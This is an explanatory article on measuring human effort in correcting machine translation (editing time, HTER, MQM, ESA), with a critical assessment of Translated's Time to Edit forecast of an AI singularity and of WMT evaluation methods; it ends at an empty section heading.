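# Human correction effort as a measure of AI capability

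## How the effort of correcting AI output is measured

Correction effort is the work a person does to bring an AI system's output up to a required standard. Programmers do this when they repair generated code, and doctors do it when they fix automatic clinical notes. Translators have done it the longest, and much of the research on measuring it comes from their field. Some people also use correction effort to gauge AI progress, reasoning that a system must be improving if experts need less and less time to fix its output. The best-known such measure is Time to Edit, from the translation company Translated, which has used it to forecast general AI. Whether it can support such a forecast depends first on what it measures.

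### Post-editing

A machine translation system produces a draft translation of a source text. Post-editing means correcting that draft until it is good enough to use, and professional translators do most of it. Sharon O'Brien's *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (2022) describes the job as a sequence in which the editor understands the source sentence and the draft, finds any errors, works out how to fix them and makes the changes. A second person may then check the result, a step known as revision, which the editor's recorded time normally doesn't include.

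Post-editing, the correction of machine translations by people, is nearly as old as machine translation. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, traces it to a late-1950s plan to translate Russian scientific papers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1966 a US committee concluded that post-editing took too much time and effort for the quality it produced, and effort has been the central question about post-editing ever since.

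The work a draft needs also depends on what the client will accept. The international standard for post-editing distinguishes a "light" edit, which only has to leave the text comprehensible, from a "full" edit, which has to match human translation. O'Brien finds the line between them hard to draw because one organisation may consider a fix essential while another considers it optional. The same draft can therefore yield two valid but quite different editing times.

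### Time, edits and mental load

Most research on correction effort borrows its three categories from Hans-Peter Krings, whose study of post-editing appeared in English in 2001. Temporal effort is the time the job takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and reordering words. Cognitive effort is the mental work of spotting errors and planning corrections. The categories are also used outside translation, and *Time Is Effort* (2025) draws on them to evaluate tools that correct grammar.

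Temporal effort is the easiest to express as a number:

Editing time = seconds spent checking and correcting the draft ÷ words in the source text

Some researchers divide editing time by the number of words in the draft instead of the source. Researchers also have to decide how to treat long pauses. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional post-editors, dropped every pause of more than five minutes.

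For technical effort the usual tool is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the corrected text:

Edit distance = fewest changes from draft to corrected text ÷ length of the text

The simplest version counts single characters. O'Brien's example is "drink" and "drunk", which are one substitution apart, or 20% of a five-letter word. Translation researchers more often count whole words, using a measure called HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate:

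HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected version

A shift moves a run of words to another place in the sentence and counts as one edit, however long the run or far the move. Human-targeted scoring compares a draft with its own corrected version instead of an independent translation, which can lower the rate considerably. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the draft "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". An independent human translation had "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" after the verb and specified the "American" New York Times. Matching that version takes four edits over 13 words, a rate of 31%. An editor who only had to make the draft correct could insert "American" and stop, for a rate of 8%. Across the study's 100 Arabic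 sentences, the average rate was 49.6% against independent translations and 33.5% against the corrected drafts.

Published HTER figures use different denominators. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the independent translations, because an editor could otherwise lower the score by writing a long correction. Other researchers divide by the length of the corrected version, as here, or by the length of the draft.

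Suppose an editor spends 50 seconds correcting the translation of a 20-word source sentence and replaces three words. Editing time is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 seconds per source word, a rate of 1,440 words an hour. If the corrected version also has 20 words, HTER is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. If the editor had instead inserted three words into a 20-word draft, the corrected version would have 23 words and HTER would be 3 ÷ 23, or about 0.13, for the same number of changes.

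HTER is based on the fewest edits that would turn the draft into the corrected text, but editors often make more. In *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) describe an editor who starts a change and then restores the original wording. The HTER is zero, even though the editor has typed, deleted and deliberated. Keystroke logs record the typing, but the deliberation is harder to measure.

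Researchers cannot observe cognitive effort directly, so they rely on signs of it. Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, tracked how often and how long editors' eyes rested on the text, and asked them to rate their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each sentence. Lacruz and colleagues counted pauses in typing, and proposed 300 milliseconds as the shortest pause worth counting, since ordinary typing can leave gaps of 150 milliseconds or more between letters. These signs do not always agree. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators paused 31 times per segment (usually a sentence) when translating from scratch and 12 times when post-editing. The drop suggests that post-editing took much less mental effort, but neither the average pause length nor the length of the opening pause showed a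 clear difference.

Correction time also doesn't always rise with the amount of editing. In *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019), five professionals corrected the same 1,047 segments, which had been machine-translated from English into Spanish. Their averages, with time given per word of the draft, were as follows.

| Editor | Seconds per word | HTER | Keystrokes per character |
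|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.88 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| B | 2.42 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| C | 3.66 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| D | 3.58 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| E | 4.23 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Editor E took 75% longer than editor B to edit the same drafts, but changed the text only slightly more and pressed the fewest keys of any editor, so the extra time was not spent typing. HTER and editing time agreed better within a single editor's work, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the segments in the same order.

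The kind of error accounts for part of the remaining gap. Koponen's survey found that wrong word endings and simple word swaps tend to go with short editing times, while scrambled word order and mistranslated idioms tend to go with long ones.

### Where the seconds go

Editing time can usefully be divided into reading, finding faults, deciding what to do about them and typing. Sangal (2022), in *Evaluating MT Systems*, similarly separates the effort of understanding a draft, working out the changes and physically making them. Krings likewise treated time as the result of mental and physical work. Lacruz and colleagues object that the parts cannot simply be added together, because editors think while they type. Even as an approximation, the division shows how loosely total editing time depends on the quality of the draft.

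Reading time depends mainly on how long and difficult the text is. Someone still has to read a flawless draft and compare it with the source. According to *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, Translated allows about one second per word for a draft that needs no changes. At that rate, the 20-word sentence above would have taken 20 of its 50 seconds even if the machine had made no mistakes.

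The other 30 seconds went on finding three faults, choosing replacements and typing them. Suppose a better system halves the faults and all of this time shrinks in proportion. The editor now needs 35 seconds, or 1.75 seconds per word, which is 30% less than before. This assumption is generous, because an editor keeps searching after finding the last fault and may search harder for one subtle error than for three obvious ones. Reading speed also affects the figure, even when the faults stay the same. If the sentence were denser and took 1.2 seconds per word to read, but still needed 30 seconds of correction, the figure would rise from 2.5 to 2.7 seconds per word.

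Editing time is also a poor measure of how serious an error is. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review that should have begun "Do not buy this product" but came out as "Do buy this product". The editor only has to add one word to fix it, whereas a clumsy but understandable sentence about battery life needed at least five edits. The review was the better draft by any measure of effort, even though a reader who trusted it would have bought a product the reviewer had warned against.

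### Counting the errors themselves

Editing time can be checked against a direct count of the errors in the draft. In one widely used method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators highlight every error, assign it to a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grade its severity. In the version set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a major error scores 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A sentence with a mistranslated verb graded as major, an awkward phrase graded as minor and a misplaced comma graded as minor punctuation would therefore score 6.1. A perfect segment scores 0, and one too garbled to analyse gets the maximum of 25.

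Careful evaluation with MQM can correct misleading results from quick ratings. Freitag and colleagues had professionals use MQM to re-examine English–German translations from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Quick overall ratings collected by the organisers had placed one of three human translations last among ten entries. Under MQM, all three ranked above every machine translation.

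Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a similar but cheaper method. Annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and label the error minor or major, without sorting errors into categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, *Error Span Annotation*). Marking the errors first is meant to make the score better informed.

Error counts depend heavily on the annotator. Kocmi and colleagues gave the same translations to two groups of ESA annotators; one marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other 1.00. Their MQM annotators marked 0.53, where an earlier MQM team had marked 3.37 on the same material. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar spread in English–Russian translations. The original WMT annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors.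 Professional linguists working without time pressure spent 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66. They also used a new annotation scheme, so time alone cannot explain the sevenfold difference. But a third group, which kept to ESA and spent 2.46 minutes, still marked 3.34. The hurried annotators probably missed many errors.

Annotators often disagree about errors in translations. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance, for which 0.667 is the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between human annotators' MQM scores was well below that on two WMT test sets. They agreed least about minor errors, which account for more of the difference between systems as systems improve. Error annotation therefore measures quality more directly than editing time does,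 but it is quite noisy, probably most of all for the best systems.

### From seconds to a forecast

Three terms from measurement theory help describe what could go wrong when measuring correction effort. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. A reliable measure gives nearly the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A confound, here, is anything other than the quality of the AI output that affects the measure. Editing time, for example, also depends on the difficulty of the text and the speed of the editor.

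The evidence suggests that editing time is a moderately reliable measure. When Scarton and colleagues compared each editor's times with the average of the other four, the correlations lay between 0.58 and 0.63. Editors agree fairly well on which segments take longer, but their times for any particular segment differ a lot. A company with thousands of edited sentences can average out most of this variation, but averaging doesn't remove confounds. If the company's texts get a little easier every year, editing times can fall even if the AI hasn't improved, and collecting more data won't correct for that.

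There is also some evidence of validity, at least for edits. Snover and colleagues found that HTER correlated at 0.63 with the average score of two human judges, whose own scores correlated with each other at only 0.48. However, the drafts came from two 2004 systems and needed roughly one edit for every three words, so the result does not establish how well effort separates drafts that are nearly right.

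The argument from editing time to AI progress needs more than this, because it depends on three inferences. The first is that if editors spend less time per word, the drafts must be better. The second is that better drafts must come from a more capable system. The third is that if the system's capability has grown at a steady rate, one can calculate when it will reach some landmark.

O'Brien cautiously accepts that correction effort should indirectly reveal something about the quality of a particular system's output, for a given language pair and topic. This inference is safe only if the texts, editors, tools and required standard stay the same, or if someone adjusts for any changes. It also assumes that editors judge the draft independently, but seeing a draft can influence what they write and accept, through what psychologists call priming and anchoring.

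Better machine translations don't by themselves show that a system is more capable in general. Translation is one skill, and general capability means ability across many kinds of task, so there must be evidence that progress in translation goes along with progress in other tasks. A forecast of general AI also requires the trend to continue and its endpoint to be meaningful. If machine drafts one day take no longer to correct than a colleague's translations, that would be a notable result for translation, but forecasters would still need a reason to think it extends to other tasks.

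## The case that editing time measures AI progress

Translated bases its case on a long record of professional translators taking less and less time to correct machine drafts. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the record at a machine translation conference in 2022, and *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* gives the company's fullest account of the argument. Translated holds that editing time is the best measure of translation quality, and that this time has fallen along a nearly straight line. If the trend continues, checking a machine's translation will soon take no longer than checking a colleague's. Translated calls that point the singularity, a word that more often means the moment when machines become more intelligent than people.

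### Two billion corrections

The data come from Matecat, a program that shows translators a machine's draft of each sentence and records how long they take to correct it. The company Translated developed it with three research institutions and European Union funding. By 2022, the company had editing times for more than 2 billion machine suggestions, collected from 136,000 freelancers working on texts that included technical documents, literature and speech transcripts. To calculate the trend, it used only completed jobs in six major European languages and left out some sentences, including any that the translator hadn't changed.

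In 2015 these translators averaged about 3.5 seconds per word, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), a technology news report. MultiLingual reports around three seconds for 2017 and just over two for late 2022. At those rates, a 10,000-word document would have taken nearly ten hours to correct in 2015 and about five and a half in late 2022.

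Several generations of technology contributed to the fall. Until 2016 the drafts came from Google's statistical system, which assembled translations from patterns in earlier ones. After that they came from Google's neural network. In 2018 Translated introduced its own system, ModernMT, which learns from each correction a translator makes, and most of its translators soon switched to it. Because the trend covers products from two companies and a major change of method, it is a better candidate for measuring the whole field than a record of one product would be.

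However, *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the company's ModernMT blog, also gives a narrower explanation. It attributes much of the progress to the system's architecture and to steady feedback from expert translators, and adds that public translation engines cannot easily match ModernMT's rate of improvement. If so, part of the fall in editing time reflects how well one company organised its work, and editing times elsewhere may have changed differently.

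The post makes a stronger point about scale, which is that Translated's record of paid work covers a far wider range of material than the tests behind developers' earlier claims to have matched human translation. Google made the most prominent of those claims in 2016. In ModernMT's account, such claims relied on a few hundred sentences of news, rated by people who were not professional translators, and on automatic scores for perhaps a thousand more. Customers who then tried the systems on other material were disappointed.

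A large sample also averages out the variation between sentences. If times for individual sentences typically differ from the average by 2 seconds per word, the uncertainty in the average is 2 seconds divided by the square root of the number of sentences. For a million independent sentences, that would be 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.002 seconds per word. A fall of 1.5 seconds per word is far too large to be chance, though a confound could still explain some of it.

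### Why time instead of edits

Translated could have tracked edit distance, which is easier to collect than editing time, or BLEU, an automatic score based on how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same text. The company objects that both can make a draft look better than it is, because a small correction may take a lot of thought.

Suppose a draft reads "The witness gave an ingenious reply" where the source means "ingenuous". Fixing it changes one of 35 characters, an edit distance of about 3%. But the draft is fluent and makes sense, so the editor has to go back to the source, decide whether the witness was being clever or candid, and perhaps look up a word. Editing time includes the seconds spent on this work, which edit distance leaves out.

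Translated sees a second advantage in having professionals do the judging. They correct texts for paying customers, to a deadline, and the company picks them with a ranking system that weighs more than 30 factors, including the quality and punctuality of their past work. They don't give scores, so they have no rating scale to interpret. The study by Freitag and colleagues described earlier offers independent support for preferring professionals, since careful annotation by professionals overturned a ranking based on quick ratings.

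Translated adds that automatic scores don't account for the type of content, the translator's competence or the time allowed for the job. This argument is weaker because, although including these factors helps a company estimate what a job will cost, it makes the quality of the machine's work harder to isolate.

### Evidence that time reflects mental effort

Academic researchers had already examined whether time captures effort that edit counts miss. The main study, *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, used 1,484 Spanish translations of 299 English sentences, produced by eight machine translation systems (Koponen, Aziz and colleagues, 2012, in the workshop volume *Post-Editing Technology and Practice*, edited by O'Brien, Simard and Specia). Eight editors, six of them professional translators, corrected the translations while software logged their time and keystrokes.

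The researchers first checked whether each measure put the eight systems in the same order as human judges had at WMT.

| Measure | Correlation with the judges' ranking |
|---|---|
| Total editing time | 0.95 |
| Seconds per word | 0.83 |
| HTER | 0.74 |
| Keystrokes | 0.67 |

Both time measures agreed with the judges' ranking better than the edit count did. With only eight systems, though, a few changes in rank make a large difference to the agreement. Most of the disagreement between the judges and seconds per word, the measure most like Translated's, came from one system that the measure ranked second and the judges ranked fifth. The measure also had fairly large differences in quality to detect, since the best system's drafts took 3.06 seconds per word to edit and the worst system's took 4.26.

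Next, the researchers chose four sentences from each editor, 32 in all, that had taken a long time to edit despite needing few changes. They matched these with 32 quicker sentences of similar length and HTER. If editing time depended only on the number of edits, the two groups should have contained similar errors.

The errors in the quick and slow sentences differed roughly as the researchers expected. Wrong word endings made up 18% of the errors in the quick sentences and 10% in the slow ones. Words of the wrong grammatical type, such as a noun in place of a verb, made up 5% in the quick sentences and 9% in the slow ones. Mistranslated idioms and misplaced phrases were also more common in the slow sentences. One system translated "at odds" word for word as "en probabilidades", or "in probabilities". Another turned a man named Stanley Brand into "the brand of Stanley". An editor can replace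 such phrases with little typing, but first has to work out what went wrong.

These results support Translated's preference for time, within limits. The groups were small, and the researchers had no direct measure of mental effort, so they inferred it from an existing ranking of errors by difficulty. Their own results called parts of that ranking into question. For instance, superfluous words ranked as fairly hard to deal with but were more common in the sentences that were edited quickly. An experiment by Sousa and colleagues, which Koponen (2016) cites in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, also supports using time. Sentences that took less time to edit were more often the ones that people labelled as needing little effort.

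In a second experiment, Koponen and colleagues had all eight editors correct the same 20 drafts. As in Scarton and colleagues' study, the editors differed more in how long they took than in how much they changed. Their habits were probably part of the reason. Some editors seemed to plan each correction before typing, while others began a change, deleted it and tried again. Translated handles this variation by averaging over a very large number of editors, which works as long as the mix of habits stays about the same from year to year.

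### One second per word

Most measures of translation quality have no natural point at which a machine has caught up with people. BLEU has none because a good translation may score badly just for using different words from the reference. Editing time is a more practical test, since editors also check translations by other people. By Translated's definition, a machine has caught up when top professionals spend as long checking its work as they spend checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

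The company puts that time at about one second per word, all of it spent reading. Subtracting this minimum makes the progress more impressive. Between 2015 and 2022, the remaining time fell from about 2.5 seconds per word to 1, so imperfect drafts were causing translators 60% less extra work.

The definition is less firm than it appears. ModernMT compares machine output with a colleague's translation that "may or may not require editing". Human translations contain errors too, so an editor would normally need more than one second per word to correct them, and machines would match human translators before reaching one second. A system that averaged one second per word would produce drafts as quick to check as flawless human work, a much higher standard than ordinary professional quality.

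In late 2022, Translated expected to reach this point around 2027 or 2028, according to MultiLingual. Trombetti was more cautious when he spoke to TNW. He expected it within the decade for the ten leading languages and for texts of average complexity. He said machines had already reached it in a few languages and subjects, but that it "may never come" for some rare languages.

### Why the line is straight

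The steady fall in editing time surprised Translated. As a system improves, the easy errors disappear first, so one might expect the remaining ones to take longer and longer to eliminate. The company's explanation is that progress did become harder, but developers' resources grew fast enough to compensate.

Suppose that each further cut of a tenth of a second takes twice the resources of the cut before. If the available resources also double every period, developers can afford exactly one more cut in each period, and editing time falls in a straight line. In symbols, with *a* for the seconds saved by each doubling of resources and *d* for the years a doubling takes:

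Seconds saved = *a* × log₂(resources now ÷ resources at the start)

Resources now ÷ resources at the start = 2^(years ÷ *d*)

Seconds saved = *a* × years ÷ *d*

The company points to three kinds of growth. Computing power doubles about every two years. The number of words translated worldwide grows by 6.2% a year, doubling every 11 to 12 years. Training methods became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019, doubling in efficiency roughly every 15 months.

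This account is reasonable, and economists of technology would recognise the pattern of steady gains from rapidly rising inputs. But Translated calls it an initial hypothesis and has not shown how the three rates combine to produce the observed slope. The account also implies that editing time would stop falling in a straight line if resources stopped growing exponentially.

Translated had also expected editing time to drop suddenly whenever a new kind of system arrived. The company suggests this didn't happen because translators could choose when to switch. If some adopt a better system in January and others wait until the following year, average editing time falls gradually even if the technology improved suddenly.

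### Better tools and lower standards

Editing time could fall for reasons other than better drafts, and Translated addresses two of them. One is that Matecat improved over the years. The company replies that the tool's effect is much smaller than a typical editing time, and that the time translators spend on perfect drafts has stayed stable. If a better screen layout or faster software had sped up the whole job, that time should have fallen too.

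The check rules out improvements that help people read and compare texts. It is less informative about features that speed up corrections, such as a quicker way to look up a term, because a perfect draft needs no corrections.

Editing time could also have fallen because translators became less thorough and let more mistakes through. Translated says this did not happen, because the number of errors per thousand words in their delivered work did not change significantly over the period. The company doesn't give yearly figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a change it would have detected.

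It does give error counts for 2022, when raw machine translations contained about 50 errors per thousand words. A top translator's corrections reduced that to about 10, and a second professional reduced it to 5. The company expected that if machine output improved to 10 errors per thousand words, the same two checks could bring the total down to 2 at no extra cost.

The error counts also suggest how editors spend their time. If they described the same texts as the two-second average, an editor would spend 2,000 seconds on a thousand words, about half of it reading. The other 1,000 seconds would go to removing 40 errors, at 25 seconds each. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much editing time could still be saved in 2022. Machine drafts then had five times as many errors as a translator's corrected version, so they were still some way from professional quality.

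### From translation to general intelligence

In its public announcement that December, Translated (2022) extended the argument from translation to AI as a whole, saying it had measured the speed at which AI was approaching the singularity. It reasoned that language is the most complex problem in AI and that translating it well requires an accurate model of reality. It also said that many AI researchers consider translation the closest thing to artificial general intelligence, but it named none of them.

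A translator needs some knowledge of the world. The Italian word "terra", for example, can mean the planet, farmland or the clay of a tennis court, and a reader can tell which only from the context. Harder cases may require knowing how a contract works or why a joke is funny. Since a text can be about anything, a system that translated every text perfectly would seem to need to understand almost everything. ModernMT calls such problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one fully would require general intelligence.

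Trombetti also argues from history, telling TNW that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". Researchers developed the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, for translation, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on it. The example is accurate, but it is mainly a reason to watch translation research for new methods.

The AI-complete argument applies to perfect translation of any text, but Translated's measure averages over commercial work in a few well-resourced languages, and Trombetti's forecast covers texts of average complexity. A system could do very well on such work and still fail on the passages that require the most understanding.

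### The claim since 2022

The company brought its forecast forward in November 2024, when it launched Lara, a system that combines a large language model with its earlier translation technology. In *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), Translated said that Lara made fewer errors than the median professional translator and that a more powerful version would probably reach "language singularity" in 2025. The company still defined the singularity by equal checking time, but the new name did not refer to AI in general.

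At the launch, Trombetti said the company's system made 2.5 errors per thousand words, down from 11 the year before, compared with 4.6 for an average translator and 1 for a perfect one, Sold reports in *Translator aims for singularity*. He promised that editing time would reach one second per word the following year. Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) puts Lara's error rate at 2.4 and mentions plans to use 20 million hours of graphics-processor time in 2025, about 17 times what Lara took to train. That increase fits the company's view that each further gain requires far more resources than the last.

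A fall from 50 errors per thousand words in 2022 to 2.5 in 2024 would be a twentyfold improvement, but the two counts may not be comparable. In 2022 a machine draft still had about 10 errors after a top translator had corrected it, yet in 2024 the average translator made only 4.6. Either professionals had become much more accurate or, more probably, the company had changed its texts or how it counted errors.

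Judging by the 2024 figures, error counts and editing time can also reach human level at different times. Lara already made fewer errors than the average translator, but Trombetti still expected the one-second mark to be a year away. Part of the gap may arise because the forecast compares machines with top professionals rather than average translators.

Later material from the company doesn't settle whether editing time reached one second per word in 2025. Translated's *Lara's New Hardware, Co-Designed With Lenovo for AI Translation* (2025) announced gains in quality and speed that June, but "speed" there means how fast the system responds, not how long an editor needs. An undated guide for business customers, Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)*, gives no current average and describes the singularity as the point where editing time "approaches zero". That cannot be right if checking a perfect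 translation takes one second per word, which is still the company's end point in *Localization Efficiency Metrics*.

Press coverage has not supplied a newer measurement. *This singularity could arrive in just four years*, published by the Spanish news site OKDIARIO in March 2026, repeats the fall in editing time from 3.5 seconds to about 2 and presents the second figure as current. Translated was already giving that figure at the end of 2022, before Lara existed. The article's four-year forecast would put the singularity around 2030, five years after the date the company gave when it launched Lara.

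## The case that it measures usefulness, and that quality needs its own test

Translated sees falling editing time as progress towards general AI. Even if it does fall to one second per word, a more modest reading is that editing time measures how useful a system is to a particular worker on a particular job. Other researchers think people should judge the quality of a draft separately, by examining the draft itself.

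### Useful for which job?

Claims of "human parity" hold that machines now translate as well as people. Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, considers these claims misleading because they are based on a few languages and on simple, informative texts such as short news reports. They are also hard to settle, since two translations without obvious mistakes may be almost impossible to rank, whereas a game of Go has a clear winner. Poibeau regards usability as more fundamental, particularly how well a system works with the translators who correct its output. Poibeau proposes no measure of usability, but correction effort is an obvious candidate.

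The same translation system can be much more useful for one job than for another. Poibeau cites a test from the 2019 WMT competition, in which systems translated audit reports and agreements from English into Czech. The machine-translated audit reports were at least as good as a human translation in syntax and general clarity. The translated agreements were practically useless, because no system kept to the terminology that each agreement defined.

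An editing time also means little unless we know how long the worker would have taken without the draft. Suppose two translators each take 2 seconds per word to correct a draft. One translates from scratch at 6 seconds per word, so the draft saves 4 seconds per word. The other has translated similar contracts for years and needs only 3, so the draft saves 1. The system is far more useful to the first translator, even though their editing times are identical.

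Editing time leaves out the work people do before they start editing. Poibeau describes the French translation of *Deep Learning*, a technical textbook, which the press praised because the machine took only twelve hours. People had first spent about three months preparing, which included compiling a dictionary of 200 technical terms and marking passages of code for the system to leave alone. Revision, which editing time would include, took another ten weeks.

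In *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*, DeCamp goes further and argues that quality itself depends on the job. An industry standard defines quality as the degree to which a product meets the customer's requirements, so customers with different readers, budgets and deadlines may want different translations of the same text.

This reading has an advantage over Translated's because it doesn't require separating the AI's effect from that of everything around it. If a better dictionary or a faster editing program shortens the job, the whole system has become more useful. Anyone using the same figures to track AI progress has to subtract those gains. The drawback of this reading is that the figures apply only to the workflow they come from.

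### Judging the draft itself

A draft that needs little editing may still be bad for a reader. The product review that told shoppers to buy a product it should have warned them against could be corrected by adding one word. Critics of effort measures conclude that people who want to know how good a translation is should ask raters.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) made this case against HTER, the word-level edit rate, in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* Researchers had come to treat HTER as a stand-in for human judgement, largely because of a 2006 study by Snover and colleagues. Graham and colleagues thought that study's evidence was too thin. It covered one language pair and two systems, one known to be good and the other poor, which almost any measure can tell apart. Snover's team had also coached the editors to keep the edit rate low,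 which gave HTER an advantage over rival scores.

The new study used drafts from 131 systems in nine language pairs. Volunteers corrected each draft with as few changes as possible, without knowing the experiment's purpose. Separately, in a method called direct assessment, online crowd workers saw the draft beside a human translation and rated how adequately it expressed the translation's meaning on a 100-point scale. The researchers added deliberately damaged drafts and discarded the ratings of workers who couldn't reliably tell them from the originals. Each draft's score was the average of at least 15 ratings.

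HTER's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English–German to 0.78 for German–English, and was below 0.6 in three of the nine pairs. Squaring these correlations shows that HTER and the ratings shared between about 30% and 60% of their variation.

HTER and direct ratings disagree enough to change the result of a competition. In a 2013 contest, 17 programs predicted the quality of translations, and the organisers scored the predictions against HTER. When Graham and colleagues later scored them against direct ratings instead, the program in fifth place moved up to first, and the one in second place dropped to seventh. The ranking changed even though HTER and the ratings agreed fairly well on this material, with a correlation of 0.68.

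Some drafts in the contest had an HTER of zero but a poor rating. In one case, the editor had wrongly left an ungrammatical Spanish sentence unchanged. In another, the raters were at fault for giving a defensible translation 43 out of 100. The machine had translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the human version used "sincero" (sincere), and the raters never saw the English. Direct ratings, much like automatic scores, can therefore be too low because a draft differs from the human translation, although a further check on Russian–English drafts suggested that this was uncommon.

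### The reply from actual editing times

Scarton and colleagues objected that a company intending to have a draft corrected needs to know how long the correction will take, which ratings don't measure. They therefore tested how well each measure ranked segments by editing time, using the 1,047 English–Spanish segments described earlier. Crowd workers had already rated the same segments for Graham's team, which allowed a direct comparison.

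| Measure | Correlation with editing time, all five editors |
|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 |
| HTER | 0.69 |
| Direct ratings | 0.52 |
| Automatic scores against an independent translation | 0.30–0.35 |

HTER predicted editing time clearly better than the ratings did, but partly because the same editors produced both the edits and the times. An editor who struggled with a sentence would tend to raise both figures. Scarton and colleagues also ran a harder test, using one editor's HTER to predict the average time of the other four. The correlations then ranged from 0.45 to 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the ratings. HTER was still the better predictor for three of the five editors, but the ratings were better for the other two.

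Much of HTER's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing how a particular editor worked. Each study's results also favoured the measure closest to its own standard, because Graham and colleagues judged HTER by its agreement with ratings, while Scarton and colleagues judged ratings by their agreement with editing time. Together, the two studies show that effort and perceived quality overlap but are not the same.

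The overlap may also shrink as drafts improve. Among the 500 segments that took the least time to correct, the ratings were only loosely related to editing time, while HTER was still fairly closely related to it. Both studies used systems from 2013 or earlier, and most drafts today are much closer to these easy segments.

### How ratings misled people about human parity

Direct judgement has also produced mistakes. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., March 2018) announced that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had rated human and machine translations one sentence at a time, and the average scores did not differ significantly, which was how the paper defined parity.

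In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the same translations differently. They showed professional translators a human and a machine version side by side and asked which was better. The translators judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged meaning, while another saw only the English and judged how well it read.

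| What raters judged | Human version preferred, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| English style, single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| English style, whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they found no significant difference either, so hiring better raters was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. Showing them whole articles did overturn it. With ties included, the share of judgements that favoured the machine fell from 50% for single sentences to 37% for whole articles.

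Rating sentences in isolation hid an inconsistency in one six-sentence article. The human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might pass in a sentence by itself, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps. An editor correcting the whole article would probably have noticed it, so editing time could have reflected a fault that the sentence ratings missed.

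The study was small, with four raters in each group who often disagreed. The machine also translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names likely. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in Microsoft's definition of parity. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and whether a study finds one depends on the number of judgements as well as on the translations.

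### How WMT judges the best systems

WMT has since adopted many of the critics' recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators judged translations in the context of whole documents, using Error Span Annotation for most language pairs and MQM for two. The organisers also made the test harder by using software to select the news articles, speech transcripts and social media posts that were likely to be hardest for machines to translate.

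Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and came top in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in six of 15. By this test, the best systems at least matched the commissioned human translations in most pairs. But people can do better than a commissioned translation. DeCamp notes that several people normally work on a professional translation, including editors and subject specialists.

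In the same campaign, strong systems still had trouble with specialised terms, unusual input and grammatical gender in some languages. A system with high average quality can therefore still fail in ways that make it unsuitable for a particular job, as one would expect if correction effort measures usefulness.

Automatic scores were again a poor substitute for human judgement. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it considerably lower. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that such scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use automatic scoring to choose among them.

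For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, without first eliminating weak entries by automatic score. It also chose a contrastive method. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a version of Error Span Annotation in which annotators assess several translations of a text at once. The November conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists a companion study of terminology whose main finding, according to its title, is that systems have more difficulty finding the right terms than using them.

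These methods are good at showing which system is better in a given year, but they don't produce a trend like Translated's. The texts change each year, and in 2025 the organisers deliberately made them harder, so a system could improve and still score lower. For 2026, WMT planned to have no human translation for comparison in many language pairs. For the others, it encouraged translators to start from a machine draft, which makes the human benchmark less independent of the machines.

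### Where the readings disagree

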